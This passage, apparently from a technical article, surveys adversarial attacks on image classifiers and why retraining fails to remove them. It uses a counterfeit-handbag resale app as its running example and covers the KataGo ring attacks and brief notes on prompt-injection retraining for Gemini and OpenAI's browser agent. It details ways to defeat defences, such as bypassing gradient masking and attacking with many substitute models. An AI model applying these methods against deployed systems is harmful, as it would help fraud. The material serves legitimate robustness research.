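The defence that Google eventually deployed uses a secret key to scramble each file's bytes, with one round of a standard encryption method, before the file reaches the private model in training or in use. Attacks developed on substitute models trained with other keys transfer poorly to this model. An attacker with large resources had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. Someone who obtained the key and the parameters could still attack the model directly. Nasr and colleagues suspect that the method works because file types have very distinct patterns, and they do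 not know whether it would work on harder tasks. Scrambling a photo this way would destroy most of what makes a handbag recognisable, so the resale app probably can't use this defence.

### Attacks that fade as models change

Larger changes to a model weaken old attacks considerably. In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) computed a PGD attack jointly against four leading image classifiers of 2015, with a budget of 16/255, and tested the altered ImageNet photos on later models. Accuracy fell from 76% on clean photos to 8% on altered ones for ResNet-101, from December 2015, but only from 83% to 57% for ViT-16, from October 2020. The attack weakened unevenly over time, with one network from May 2018 keeping 49% accuracy and another from March 2019 keeping only 29%.

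The experiment compares models that differ much more than two monthly versions of the app's classifier would. Many of the later models had new architectures, and some had far more training data. Yet a five-year-old attack lowered even ViT-16's accuracy to 57%, 26 points below its accuracy on clean photos. The 57% doesn't measure ViT-16's robust accuracy, because nobody computed an attack on ViT-16 itself.

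The researchers were interested in fading attacks because of tools like Fawkes, a program with more than 500,000 downloads that makes small changes to people's photos before they post them, in the hope that a face recognition system trained on these photos will fail to recognise the same people later. This is data poisoning, an attack on the training data. The person posting the photo has to act first, because the changes are fixed once a company has copied it, and the company can then wait for a better model. The 2021 version of Fawkes produced a 100% error rate on the model it targeted, but it failed against a newer model called MagFace. Switching to the 2021 version also did not help people who had used the older, weaker one. When half of a person's photos carried each version's changes, the model targeted by the 2021 version misidentified that person only 6% of the time.

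A company that doesn't want to wait can train on photos altered by the same public tool. After Radiya-Dixit and colleagues did this with photos of other people, their system recognised users of the tools as reliably as everyone else. They point out that their task was easier than adversarial training because the attack could not change in response to the model.

The order is reversed for the counterfeiter, who chooses a photo after the company has released its model. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues note that this order favours the attacker in attacks on a finished model.

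After each update, the company can run the new model on the photos it has already stored and have a person check every item that has moved from a bottle class to a bag class. Some of these will be ordinary errors that the update has corrected, but others may be counterfeits whose perturbation worked only on the old model. This check would expose past fraud, but it would not stop the next upload.

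### Attacks designed to survive updates

An attacker who expects updates can prepare for them. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Sustainability of Adversarial Examples in Class-Incremental Learning*, studied models that keep adding classes, as the resale app would if it started to accept suitcases and then umbrellas. They trained networks on ten of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, a collection of small photos, and then added ten classes at a time. The attacker had only the first version's parameters but knew the names of all the classes that would be added. The attacker wanted a single perturbation that would make every later version classify any photo as one chosen class.

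Averaged over all ten versions and nine ways of updating the model, a standard gradient attack succeeded 21.64% of the time, while an attack designed to keep working after updates succeeded 50.07% of the time. The latter combined gradients from the first version with a general representation of the chosen class from CLIP, a network trained on captioned web images. This pushed the perturbation towards features of the class that a later version would probably also use. The researchers also randomly rotated, shifted and rescaled the training images so that the perturbation would not depend too closely on one model.

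Both averages include the first version, on which the attacker computed the perturbation. Without it, the new attack's average success was 35%, still about 29 points above the average for the attacks it was compared with. The budget was 32/255, four times the usual one for small photos. When Liu and colleagues reduced it to 16/255 with "skyscraper" as the chosen class, success fell from 77% to 54%. Success also depended on the chosen class, averaging 87% for "bicycle" and 18% for "cloud" over five of the updating methods.

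The new attack did worst, at 9%, against models updated by simple fine-tuning on the new classes. But these models had lost so much accuracy on the older classes that their clean accuracy averaged only 26%, so this kind of update is no use to the company even if it stops old attacks.

### Updates that make safe photos vulnerable

The average result of an attack can also hide changes in its results on individual photos. Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, compared seven published CIFAR-10 models designed to resist attacks. They recomputed the attack for each model on 2,000 test photos with a budget of 8/255. They then treated each pair of models as an update from one to the other and counted the photos on which the attack failed against the old model but succeeded against the new one.

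Even when the new model was more robust on average, roughly 2% to 6% of all test photos became vulnerable. In one such update, robust accuracy rose from 58.45% to 59.35%, but 6.3% of the photos became vulnerable while 7.2% became safe. If the newly vulnerable photos include the handbag models that counterfeiters copy most, the update has made the app less secure in practice.

The company can find such cases by testing every version of the model on the same photos and recording the result for each photo. It then needs to look at the photos whose results changed, especially those of expensive goods, as well as at the average result.

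Angioni and colleagues tried to prevent these reversals by fine-tuning the new model on freshly computed attacks and penalizing it for departing from the old model's output wherever the old model had resisted attack. In the update above, this reduced the newly vulnerable share from 6.3% to 6.0%. Over ten updates, the average reduction was only 0.18 percentage points. The researchers say the method mitigates the problem but does not prevent it.

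One of the methods they used for comparison fine-tuned the new model on ordinary photos, with a penalty for departing from the old model's output on photos that the old model had classified correctly. In one update, this raised the new model's clean accuracy from 87.1% to 94.7% but lowered its robust accuracy from 59.4% to 16.0%. A company that checked only clean accuracy would have released that version as a success. The app's ordinarily trained classifier has little robustness to lose, though, whereas this model started with a considerable amount.

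### Issuing a series of different versions

Companies could instead try to make successive versions as different as possible. *Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning* (Ding, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2024) considers a company whose model has leaked and that has no new training data. Changing the random starting values or the order of the training photos is not enough, because the resulting models are still similar enough for attacks to transfer easily between them.

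Their method trains each version on the real photos plus a different set of artificial images that have nothing to do with the task, labelled as one of the existing classes. The versions still learn to recognise the real photos, but they also learn different irrelevant features, so they have different weaknesses. The researchers trained 50 candidates and chose eight, one at a time, always taking the candidate that best resisted attacks computed on all the versions already chosen.

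On CIFAR-10, the candidates averaged 91.4% clean accuracy, compared with 92.1% for a model trained normally. The researchers submitted only attacks that had fooled the earlier version they were computed on. On average, 19% of these also fooled another version in the series, compared with 13% for photos of skin lesions and 2% for faces.

These low rates apply to an attacker who uses only one old version. Each leak gives the attacker another model on which to compute attacks. On CIFAR-10, an attacker who had all seven earlier versions succeeded against the eighth 75.2% of the time. Ding and colleagues then added a filter designed to detect inputs computed on earlier versions, which lowered the success rate to 22.5%.

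If each release of the resale app runs on sellers' phones, the counterfeiter can keep every old version. Given this result, the company's transfer tests should therefore check new versions against attacks computed on all the old ones together. The counterfeiter will also have the newest version and can attack it directly, so a series of different versions only helps while the current one is secret.

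### When the test itself is wrong

If a recomputed attack fails, the model may be robust or the attack may be weak. The simplest mistake is to use a single-step attack where many steps are needed. But even a long PGD attack can miss errors. *SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) explains one reason. PGD raises the loss, which depends only on the probability of the correct class. This differs slightly from the attack's goal, which is to make a wrong class more probable than the correct one.

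In their example, PGD reduced the probability of the correct class to 30.3%. The rest was spread over nine wrong classes, none of which got more than 20.2%, so the classifier still gave the correct answer. Another altered version of the same image had a lower loss but fooled the model, because the correct class had 34.7% and one wrong class had 57.5%.

Their own attack therefore targets the gap between the correct class and the strongest wrong one. On a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist attacks, PGD with 500 steps and a budget of 8/255 succeeded on 48.47% of the images. The new attack, with the same budget and number of steps, succeeded on 54.43%. A team that relied on PGD would have overstated the network's robust accuracy by about six points. This error is far smaller than the difference between a replayed and a recomputed attack, but easily large enough to reverse the ranking of two versions.

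Misleading gradients can cause much larger errors. Suppose the app rounds every pixel value to one of eight brightness levels before classifying a photo. Rounding usually erases a tiny change to a pixel, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. PGD then has no direction to follow, and the model appears perfectly robust. The attacker can get around this by computing the gradient without the rounding, then checking the result with the rounding restored.

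In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini demonstrates a similar failure in a defence published at a leading computer security conference. The defended model was 92% accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images. When Carlini ran the attack supplied with the defence on a subset of the images, accuracy rose to 100%. He reasoned that if following the gradient in one direction made the model more accurate, following it in the opposite direction should make it less accurate. He changed one character in the code so that the attack minimised the loss instead of maximising it, and accuracy fell to 5%.

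The 100% result should have been a warning that the attack was faulty. The budget always allows an attack to leave an input unchanged, so a proper attack can never increase the number of correct answers a model gives.

Tests can also make a defence look better than it is when the attack takes no account of that defence. Nasr and colleagues tried a private model that read slightly different parts of each file from the published one. Attacks computed on a single substitute did much worse against it, and a team that stopped there would have reported a good defence. The researchers then trained up to 4,096 substitutes, each with its own random guess at which parts the private model read, and attacked them all together, which raised the success rate above 90%. They got a similar result with a defence that trains the public model so that its gradients differ from the private model's. This defence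 worked against an attacker who used only the public model, but lost much of its effect once the attacker trained more substitutes in the same way.

The company can catch many faulty tests by comparing their results. An attacker with the parameters can always submit an input computed on a substitute, so a direct attack should never do worse than a transfer attack with the same budget. If it does, the direct attack is at fault, and misleading gradients are a likely cause. The company can also check an attack by increasing its budget. A large enough budget lets an attacker turn every photo plain grey, which must reduce accuracy to about chance. If accuracy stays well above chance however large the budget becomes, the attack is not working. *SDM* reports that raising the budget from 8/255 to 24/255 increased PGD's success on one defended network from 56.55% to 99.43%.

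These checks can expose a bad test, but passing them doesn't prove that the test has found every error. Carlini, who has broken many published defences, says he can tell within two days whether a new defence for image classifiers works. A team without that experience should expect its first robust accuracy figure to be too high.

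## Why fresh data leaves the weakness in place

An attack recomputed on a retrained classifier usually works about as well as the last one did. This is partly because of how companies train and release classifiers, which would apply to any kind of model. The rest of the reason depends on what neural networks learn, and researchers have only hypotheses about it. Gorton and Lewis (2025) write in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that no explanation is widely accepted.

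### What a low average loss leaves open

Suppose that a share $q$ of all the inputs the training distribution produces are of some rare kind that the model gets badly wrong. The average loss then has two parts:

$$R(\theta)=(1-q)\,R_{\text{ordinary}}(\theta)+q\,R_{\text{rare}}(\theta)$$

If $q$ is one in a billion and the average loss on the rare inputs is 10, those inputs add 0.00000001 to a total loss that might be 0.1. A training set of a million photos will almost certainly contain none of them. Another million photos won't help, because the rare inputs are just as rare among those.

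The linear classifier from earlier shows how small such a share can be. It had 3,072 weights of size 0.01, and the handbag photo scored 0.5. If coin tosses decide whether each pixel value moves up or down by 8/255, at least 2,333 of the 3,072 tosses must go the attacker's way to reverse the decision. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sum of independent random terms strays from its average, gives

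$$P(\text{reversal})\le\exp\!\left(-\frac{0.5^2}{2\times3072\times(0.01\times8/255)^2}\right)\approx e^{-413}<10^{-179}$$

A company that collected a trillion such photos a day for a trillion years would still have practically no chance of finding one.

But real photos don't vary like this. A different lens or lamp changes neighbouring pixels together. If the 3,072 values move in 64 blocks of 48, with one coin toss per block, and the weights within each block have the same sign, the probability of a reversal is about one in 80,000. A large dataset could easily contain such a case. The calculation also assumes that the photo's score is far from the point where the class changes. A photo that scored only 0.02 would change class about one time in eight even if every pixel value had its own coin toss.

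Some evidence suggests that ordinary photos trigger related errors. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary networks with networks trained on attacks, using the 50,000 unaltered photos of the ImageNet validation set. In their main comparisons, the ordinary network misclassified 4.3% to 5.0% of the photos while the attack-trained network classified them correctly. In one comparison, filtering out fine detail corrected the ordinary network's answer on 31.8% of these photos. The researchers conclude that fragile patterns can mislead a network even on unaltered photos. Some of these photos probably lie near a decision boundary, where any two networks may disagree and any small change may correct the answer, so the 4.3% to 5.0% may overstate the effect. Cropping 2% from the edges removed about a third of the photos from the group that only the ordinary network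 got wrong, but others replaced them and the group's size hardly changed.

So a company's data may contain some trace of the weakness. The extremely small probability applies to perturbations that would need thousands of independent coincidences to arise by chance, which are the kind an attacker computes.

The argument from average loss explains why ordinary training is unlikely to remove a weakness, but not why the weakness exists, since a model with a low average loss could also happen to be robust.

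### The attacker chooses last

The counterfeiter chooses a photo after the company has released its model. Suppose the company can release one of two versions of its classifier, each with a single blind spot:

| | Crooked photo | Dark photo |
|---|---|---|
| Version A | fooled | correct |
| Version B | correct | fooled |

If the counterfeiter had to commit to crooked photos first, the company would release version B and lose nothing. In practice the company releases first. If it releases B, the counterfeiter uploads dark photos, and if it switches to A next month, the counterfeiter goes back to crooked ones. In general, with $a$ for the attack,

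$$\min_\theta\max_a L(\theta,a)\;\ge\;\max_a\min_\theta L(\theta,a)$$

The attacker chooses after the company on the left side and before it on the right. If being fooled counts as a loss of 1, the left side equals 1 in this example and the right side equals 0. Retraining on fresh data gives the company another turn, but the attacker still moves after it. The company also needs a month to collect and label photos, while a counterfeiter with a copy of the model can run 20 steps of PGD almost immediately.

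If a version C handled both kinds of photo, both sides would be 0, and the counterfeiter would gain nothing by moving last. So the attacker can beat a new release only if it has a weakness too. Large neural networks trained in the ordinary way have nearly always had one so far, and there are at least three explanations for this.

### Patterns that new photos teach again

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace the weakness to the data. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

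$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]\ge\rho>0$$

It is robustly useful if it still does so after the worst allowed change:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0$$

Suppose the resale app's model can measure an item's outline and the fine grain of its surface, and both features average +0.8 for handbags and −0.8 for bottles. A small perturbation can move the outline feature by 0.1 but the grain feature by 1.5. An attack on handbag photos can therefore lower the outline average to +0.7, which still indicates a handbag, and the grain average to −0.7, which indicates a bottle. Ordinary training doesn't favor the outline, because both features predict the label equally well on ordinary photos. Next month's handbags have the same grain, so a model retrained on them will rely on it again.

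To test whether such patterns exist in real data, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which they were the main useful information:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training image, they picked a target class, either at random or by a fixed rule that depended on the true class.
3. They computed a small perturbation that made the classifier give the target class.
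4. They relabelled the altered image with the target class, so that to a person nearly all the labels looked wrong.
5. They trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way and tested it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

They did the same with a simplified version of ImageNet. The new networks got these shares of the ordinary test images right:

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Simplified ImageNet |
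|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random target classes | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, fixed target classes | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row provides the strongest evidence. If the rule labeled every cat a "deer", a network that learned only from what people can see would also call cats deer on the test and get almost everything wrong. The actual network got 43.7% right, so the perturbations must have carried information that also helps to classify untouched photos.

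*Distill* published several critical comments on this experiment, with replies. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that the perturbations also contained faint traces of robust features. He took ten features from a robust linear model and trained a classifier on those alone. It scored 23.5% after training on the random-target images, so part of the result in the middle row does not come from fragile patterns. After training on the fixed-target images it scored 6.8%, worse than guessing. Goh concluded that the fixed-target result is more reliable, and Ilyas's group replied that they had designed it with this problem in mind.

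In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (2019), Eric Wallace questioned whether the perturbations were needed. He trained a network briefly, to 63.1% test accuracy, and collected the 18,768 training images it got wrong. He left the images unaltered and labelled them with the network's wrong answers. A new network trained only on these reached 49.7% accuracy on the ordinary test. Wallace argued that the labels leak information about the network that produced them, a process known as distillation. In another test, a network that could read digits labelled pictures of clothing as digits. A second network trained on those labelled pictures then read 91% of real digits correctly.

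*Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) accepts the word "distillation" but argues that it supports the group's view, since a new network can learn something useful from the old one's answers only if the old one relies on useful features. That seems right, but the features in Wallace's experiment may be visible ones, such as the green backgrounds that a network associates with frogs in the reply's own example. Learning from wrong labels is therefore not enough to show that the useful patterns are fragile, and the case for that depends on the fixed-target experiment.

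Preetum Nakkiran raised the most damaging objection in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019). He computed perturbations that fooled one CIFAR-10 network but not ten others trained the same way from different random starting values. With perturbations limited to 8/255, these attacks fooled the target network 98.6% of the time, about as often as PGD, but transferred to a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for PGD. When he repeated the fixed-target experiment with them, the new network classified 2.5% of the ordinary test images correctly, compared with 23.7% with PGD perturbations. So some adversarial examples exploit quirks of one network and contain no pattern worth learning.

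Nakkiran also built a dataset with no fragile features. Every image is almost all black or almost all white, with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear rule resists any change of up to 0.9 per pixel on a scale from −1 to 1. Nakkiran trained a network on 10,000 of these images until it had memorised nearly all the wrong labels. A change of 0.01 per pixel was then enough to change its answer on almost every test image. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust. The resale app's staff presumably mislabel some photos too, and a network that memorises those mistakes may develop weaknesses that depend on that month's errors.

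Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that every adversarial example comes from useful features, or that the data are the only cause. A footnote in the original paper allowed for other causes. They argued that removing accidental flaws will not be enough as long as some attacks exploit useful patterns. Their account of retraining depends only on this narrower claim, which none of the comments refutes.

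Later work supports a mixture of both. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) measured how much each attack on a target network changed the output of an ensemble of four other networks, which were trained the same way from different random starting values. If the ensemble's output hardly changed, they classed the attack as a bug of the target network. With very small budgets, a sizeable share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 were bugs. Above a certain budget, most exploited patterns that the other networks had also learned. The two kinds also react differently when the altered image is flipped, cropped or slightly rotated. About 95% of ordinary PGD examples kept their wrong class, while about 86% of those designed not to transfer returned to the correct one.

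Ilyas and colleagues had also tried to remove the fragile patterns from the data. They took a network trained on attacks and generated images that kept only what this network responded to. A new network trained on those images in the ordinary way gained some robustness, which suggests that the data matter as well as the training method. But when Crawford and colleagues repeated this at a perturbation size of 8/255, robust accuracy was only 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. They found that the cleaned images still contained fragile patterns.

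*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) raises a more basic doubt about whether fragile patterns are as useful as ordinary image features. If they were, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone. A pattern that only helps to tell ten fixed classes apart may be specific to that task.

### Too few photos to be robust

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, put the weakness down to a shortage of data. They studied a problem simple enough for exact proofs, with two equally likely classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. Each input is a list of $d$ numbers, made by adding random noise to the centre of its class:

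$$x=y\,\theta^{*}+\sigma g,\qquad \lVert\theta^{*}\rVert_2=\sqrt d$$

Here $\theta^{*}$ is the unknown centre of class +1, $g$ is a list of independent standard normal values, and $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise. The learner has to estimate $\theta^{*}$ from labelled examples. If $\sigma$ is at most a constant times $d^{1/4}$, a single example is enough for 99% accuracy. The classifier uses that example, multiplied by its label, as its weights.

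Resisting an attacker who may change every number by $\varepsilon$ takes more. At the upper end of that noise range and for moderately small budgets, the number of examples $n$ needed satisfies

$$\frac{c}{\log d}\;\le\;\frac{n}{\varepsilon^2\sqrt d}\;\le\;c'$$

where $c$ and $c'$ are constants. With fewer examples than the lower limit, any learning method whatever will have an expected error under attack close to one half or worse. With a fixed budget, the extra data needed grows roughly as $\sqrt d$.

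A worked example shows where the difference comes from. Let there be 10,000 numbers per input, with class centres at +1 or −1 in each and noise of standard deviation 5. The attacker may change each number by 0.5, a tenth of the typical noise. The classifier averages its training examples, each multiplied by its label, and uses the result as its weights:

| Training examples | Error on ordinary inputs | Error under attack |
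|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 0.01% | nearly 100% |
| 4 | practically 0% | about 71% |
| 10 | practically 0% | about 0.5% |
| 25 | practically 0% | practically 0% |

When a classifier is trained on a single example, most of each weight is noise. On a new ordinary input this noise mostly cancels, because it is independent of the noise in that input. But an attacker can match the perturbation to the signs of all 10,000 weights, so the noise in the weights strengthens the attack. Averaging more examples reduces that noise.

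Suppose a company with such a classifier retrains it every month on one new example and discards the old one. A typical input scores about 10,000. An attack computed on last month's weights fails because it lowers this month's score by only about 800, but a recomputed attack lowers it by about 20,000 and succeeds. Szegedy and colleagues found much the same in their experiment with two halves of a digit dataset. If the company kept its old examples and averaged them all, the weakness would be almost gone within a year.

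Schmidt and colleagues prove that, in this model, enough fresh ordinary data removes the averaging classifier's weakness without any training on attacks. Training on average loss can therefore produce a robust model in at least some cases.

An attacker doesn't always have to wait for the release. In the proof of the lower limit, an attacker who has the training examples needs only one perturbation per class to defeat every learning method. Someone who obtained the app's training photos could therefore do much of the work before the release.

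The amount of extra data needed for robustness depends heavily on the kind of data. In a second model, every number is +1 or −1, and a classifier that first rounds each value to the nearer of the two needs only one example to resist any change smaller than 1. This may partly explain why researchers have had more success with robustness on handwritten digits, which are nearly black and white. Adding a rounding step helped on digits but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

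Photos of handbags are far more complicated than noise around two points, and the constants in the bound can't be used to estimate how many photos a real network would need. In the same paper's experiments, robust accuracy did take more images than ordinary accuracy, but the most robust networks had trained on attacks. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* that some of the extra images in such training can be unlabelled. However, *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) cites a proof that more data can widen the gap in ordinary accuracy between robust and standard models.

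### Classes that fill the space of images

Salvatore and colleagues start from the finished network and ask how large its classes are. Their main measure of how many directions a class varies in is the participation ratio:

$$d_{\text{PR}}=\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}$$

Each $\lambda_j$ is the variance along one of the main directions in which the images differ. If the images vary equally in two directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 2. The ratio is about 3,060 out of 3,072 for a standard network, as given earlier, and about 10 for real photos of one class. A second measure, based on the distances between neighbouring images, gave about 20 for real photos and at least 500 for the network.

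To show how the size of a class affects its distance from other images, the researchers consider a class shaped like a $d$-dimensional ellipsoid in a space of $D$ dimensions. The average squared distance from a random image to the class is about

$$\frac{D-d}{6}+\max\Big\{0,\sqrt{d/6}-r\Big\}^2$$

where $r$ is a typical radius. In their example with 3,072 values, it falls from about 500 for a class with few dimensions to about 50 for one with all of them. That is still a long way for an attacker. Changing every value by 8/255 gives a squared distance of about 3, so the ellipsoid illustrates the trend without accounting for real attacks.

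The better evidence is the correlation, described earlier, between smaller classes and higher robust accuracy across 18 CIFAR-10 networks. Random images also tended to be farther from the smaller classes. Even the most robust networks had about 250 dimensions by the participation ratio. In the few classes with the lowest dimensions, some images generated from noise looked to people like a horse, a dog or a deer. Images generated the same way for standard networks still looked like noise.

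CLIP is the most relevant case for retraining because it was trained on a massive set of captioned images instead of a fixed list of classes. Salvatore and colleagues generated small images that CLIP matched closely to "a photo of a cat" or "a photo of a truck". These scored about 2,650, while real photos of cats and trucks scored 10 and 11. At full size, with 150,528 values per image, the sets of matching images scored over 135,000 and real photos about 20. A meaningless string of letters used as a caption gave about the same result as "a photo of a bedroom". Training on a huge and varied dataset evidently had not made CLIP's classes small.

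This suggests that fresh photos don't help because photos of handbags vary mainly in a few directions, and next month's photos vary in much the same ones. As training data, they provide very little information about the thousands of other directions an attacker can use.

However, high dimension and fragility may go together partly because the method measures much the same thing twice. The researchers produced the images of each class by altering random noise, which varies in all 3,072 directions. If a tiny change makes a network classify noise as a "cat", the resulting images are still almost pure noise, so their measured dimension will be close to 3,072 for that reason alone. More robust networks need larger changes, which leave less of the original noise. The researchers also measured distances from real photos, and these closely tracked the distances from noise. That supports using noise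 to measure distance but doesn't remove the problem with dimension.

### Whether all three accounts can hold

The accounts mostly answer different questions, so they can all be partly true. A fragile but useful pattern gives an attacker a direction in which to move a photo. Noise from a limited sample adds more directions, which change with each new sample, and together they may be why a network's classes are so large. Salvatore and colleagues consider the need for more data consistent with their view. They are less satisfied with fragile patterns as the only explanation, because robust networks seem to shrink their classes as a whole instead of ignoring a few features.

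The accounts do disagree about what would happen with far more ordinary data:

| Account | Robust accuracy as ordinary data grows | What would remove the weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fragile but useful patterns | Stays low | Stopping the model from using them |
| Too little data | Eventually rises | Enough additional data |
| Classes that are too large | Stays low unless the classes shrink | Making the classes smaller |

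The CLIP result is only weak evidence against the idea that models are vulnerable simply because they have too little training data. It comes from one very large training set, so it cannot show how vulnerability changes as the amount of data grows. A better test would be to train the same network on increasing amounts of ordinary data, recompute the attack each time, and also measure the size of the classes.

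Testing old perturbations on a network trained on entirely new photos would also help identify the source of the weakness. The perturbations should keep some of their effect if the network learns the same fragile patterns from the new data, but lose nearly all of it if the weakness comes from noise in a small sample. In the experiment with two halves of the digit data, old perturbations lost much of their effect but not all of it, which suggests that both causes contribute.

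None of the 18 networks was designed to have smaller classes, so the correlation can't show whether shrinking the classes would make a network robust. Gorton and Lewis did change the suspected cause directly when they tested a fourth account, called superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions and the features interfere with one another. The interference is usually small, but an attacker can make many small effects add up. In toy networks that squeezed 100 features into 20 dimensions, increasing the overlap generally made the networks more vulnerable, and training on attacks reduced the overlap. Nobody knows how to control the overlap in a real image network, so there they could test only whether training on attacks reduces it, and only indirectly.

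The company can run a small version of the data test on its own classifier by training one model on a quarter of its stored photos, one on half and one on all of them, then recomputing the attack against each model. If robust accuracy stays close to zero as the number of photos quadruples, another year of uploads is unlikely to raise it, though a far larger number of photos might.

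## Retraining on the attacks themselves

If another year of ordinary photos won't remove the weakness, the resale company can retrain on the 500 altered handbag photos its checkers have caught.

### The case for using recorded attacks

Retraining on recorded attacks is quick because the company already has the photos and a way to retrain, and nobody has to compute a gradient. It also works against the attacks it covers. When Lowd and Meek retrained their spam filters on attacked messages, the filters blocked about as much spam as they had before the attack.

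Retraining on the attacks can even stop an attacker without making the model robust, by making attacks unprofitable. Suppose each new way of altering photos costs the counterfeiter 300 euros in trial and error, and each bag sold brings a profit of 60 euros. A method that works for a month and sells 40 bags earns 2,400 euros. If the company notices after three sales and retrains that night, the method earns only 180 euros, and the counterfeiter loses 120.

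That argument depends on the 300 euros. A counterfeiter with a copy of the retrained model can run PGD on it in seconds, and then a single sale covers the cost. Retraining on recorded attacks is therefore a poor defence against people who compute their attacks, though it works well against those who make them by hand.

Some of the best evidence comes from the board game Go. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays far better than people, yet researchers trained an opponent that beat a 2022 version in 97% of games. Amateurs can beat this same opponent. It wins by getting KataGo to form a ring of stones, which KataGo wrongly treats as safe until the opponent captures it.

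From December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08% of the program's training games from hand-written positions of this kind, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. This small share was enough to stop the known attack. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports that the retrained program never lost to the original opponent.

### New opponents for the retrained program

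Tseng and colleagues then trained the old opponent further against the retrained KataGo. The opponent's win rate rose back from 0% to 92%, using 8% as much computing as the defence. The new strategy was a slight variant of the old one. The researchers could query KataGo's network on any position but did not use its parameters.

They also tested their own version of KataGo, trained through nine rounds of attack and defence. In each round they trained the program against the latest opponent, then trained that opponent further to beat the improved program. These are the results of the main attacks, with the number of positions the program examined before each move. KataGo is already superhuman when it examines 64 positions.

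| Program under attack | Attack | Positions per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | KataGo gives away two stones for nothing | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring of stones | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring around a very small group | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Long ring, by a newly trained opponent | 512 | 81% |

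KataGo's developer had added positions from both December attacks to the training data before the May 2024 result. People can hardly tell many of the ring attacks apart and find them equally easy to counter. The program had apparently learned to handle particular rings without learning what makes a ring unsafe.

Retraining did shift the computing burden onto the attacker. Over the nine rounds, training the opponents took 18 times as much computing as training the program against them. But the attacker needed to succeed only once, and the opponent in the last row of the table was trained with less than 5% of the computing used to train the program itself. It reached a 60% win rate at 256 positions per move sooner than the original opponent had learned to beat the undefended KataGo.

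When the program examined 4,096 positions per move, that opponent won only 4% of games and stopped improving. The opponent that won 42% when the program examined 65,536 positions had been trained with 26% as much computing as the program. Looking further ahead therefore gave the program some protection, at least against the attack that used less computing. The app's classifier has no equivalent, since it answers after a single run through the network.

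Developers of language models use a similar cycle of retraining against text that causes a model to follow an attacker's instructions. Google DeepMind said in May 2025 that it trained Gemini on attacks found by an automated search and kept testing new versions with attacks adapted to them. In December 2025, OpenAI described the same kind of repeated training for its browser agent and said that such attacks were unlikely ever to be fully solved.

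### Computing new attacks at every step

In the Go experiments, the opponent stayed fixed while the program trained against it. Adversarial training shortens that delay to a single update. Retraining on $m$ recorded attacks solves

$$\min_\theta\;\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}L(\theta,x_i+\delta_i,y_i)$$

where each $\delta_i$ stays the same however much the parameters $\theta$ change. Adversarial training instead solves

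$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

Here the worst perturbation depends on $\theta$, so the training program has to find it again after every update:

1. Take a batch of labelled photos.
2. Give each photo a random perturbation within the budget.
3. Hold the parameters fixed and run several steps of PGD to raise the loss.
4. Hold the altered photos fixed and change the parameters slightly to lower the loss on them, using the correct labels.
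5. Discard the altered photos and go on to the next batch.

It isn't obvious that the fourth step lowers the maximum, because the worst perturbation moves when the parameters do. Danskin's theorem, a result from optimisation, says that for a small enough change this doesn't matter. If $\delta^*$ is the single worst perturbation and the loss is smooth, then

$$\nabla_\theta\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)=\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x+\delta^*,y)$$

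Real networks are not perfectly smooth, and PGD only approximates $\delta^*$, so the theorem justifies the method but does not guarantee that it works. The theorem also suggests that a weak attack in the third step can make the program lower the loss in the wrong places.

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) tested what it took to bring a strong attack's success rate below 10% on spam classifiers built from language models of different sizes. Training on a weaker attack did not achieve this at any size. When trained on the strong attack, a model ten times larger needed about 62% fewer training examples to reach the target, but around four times as much computation.

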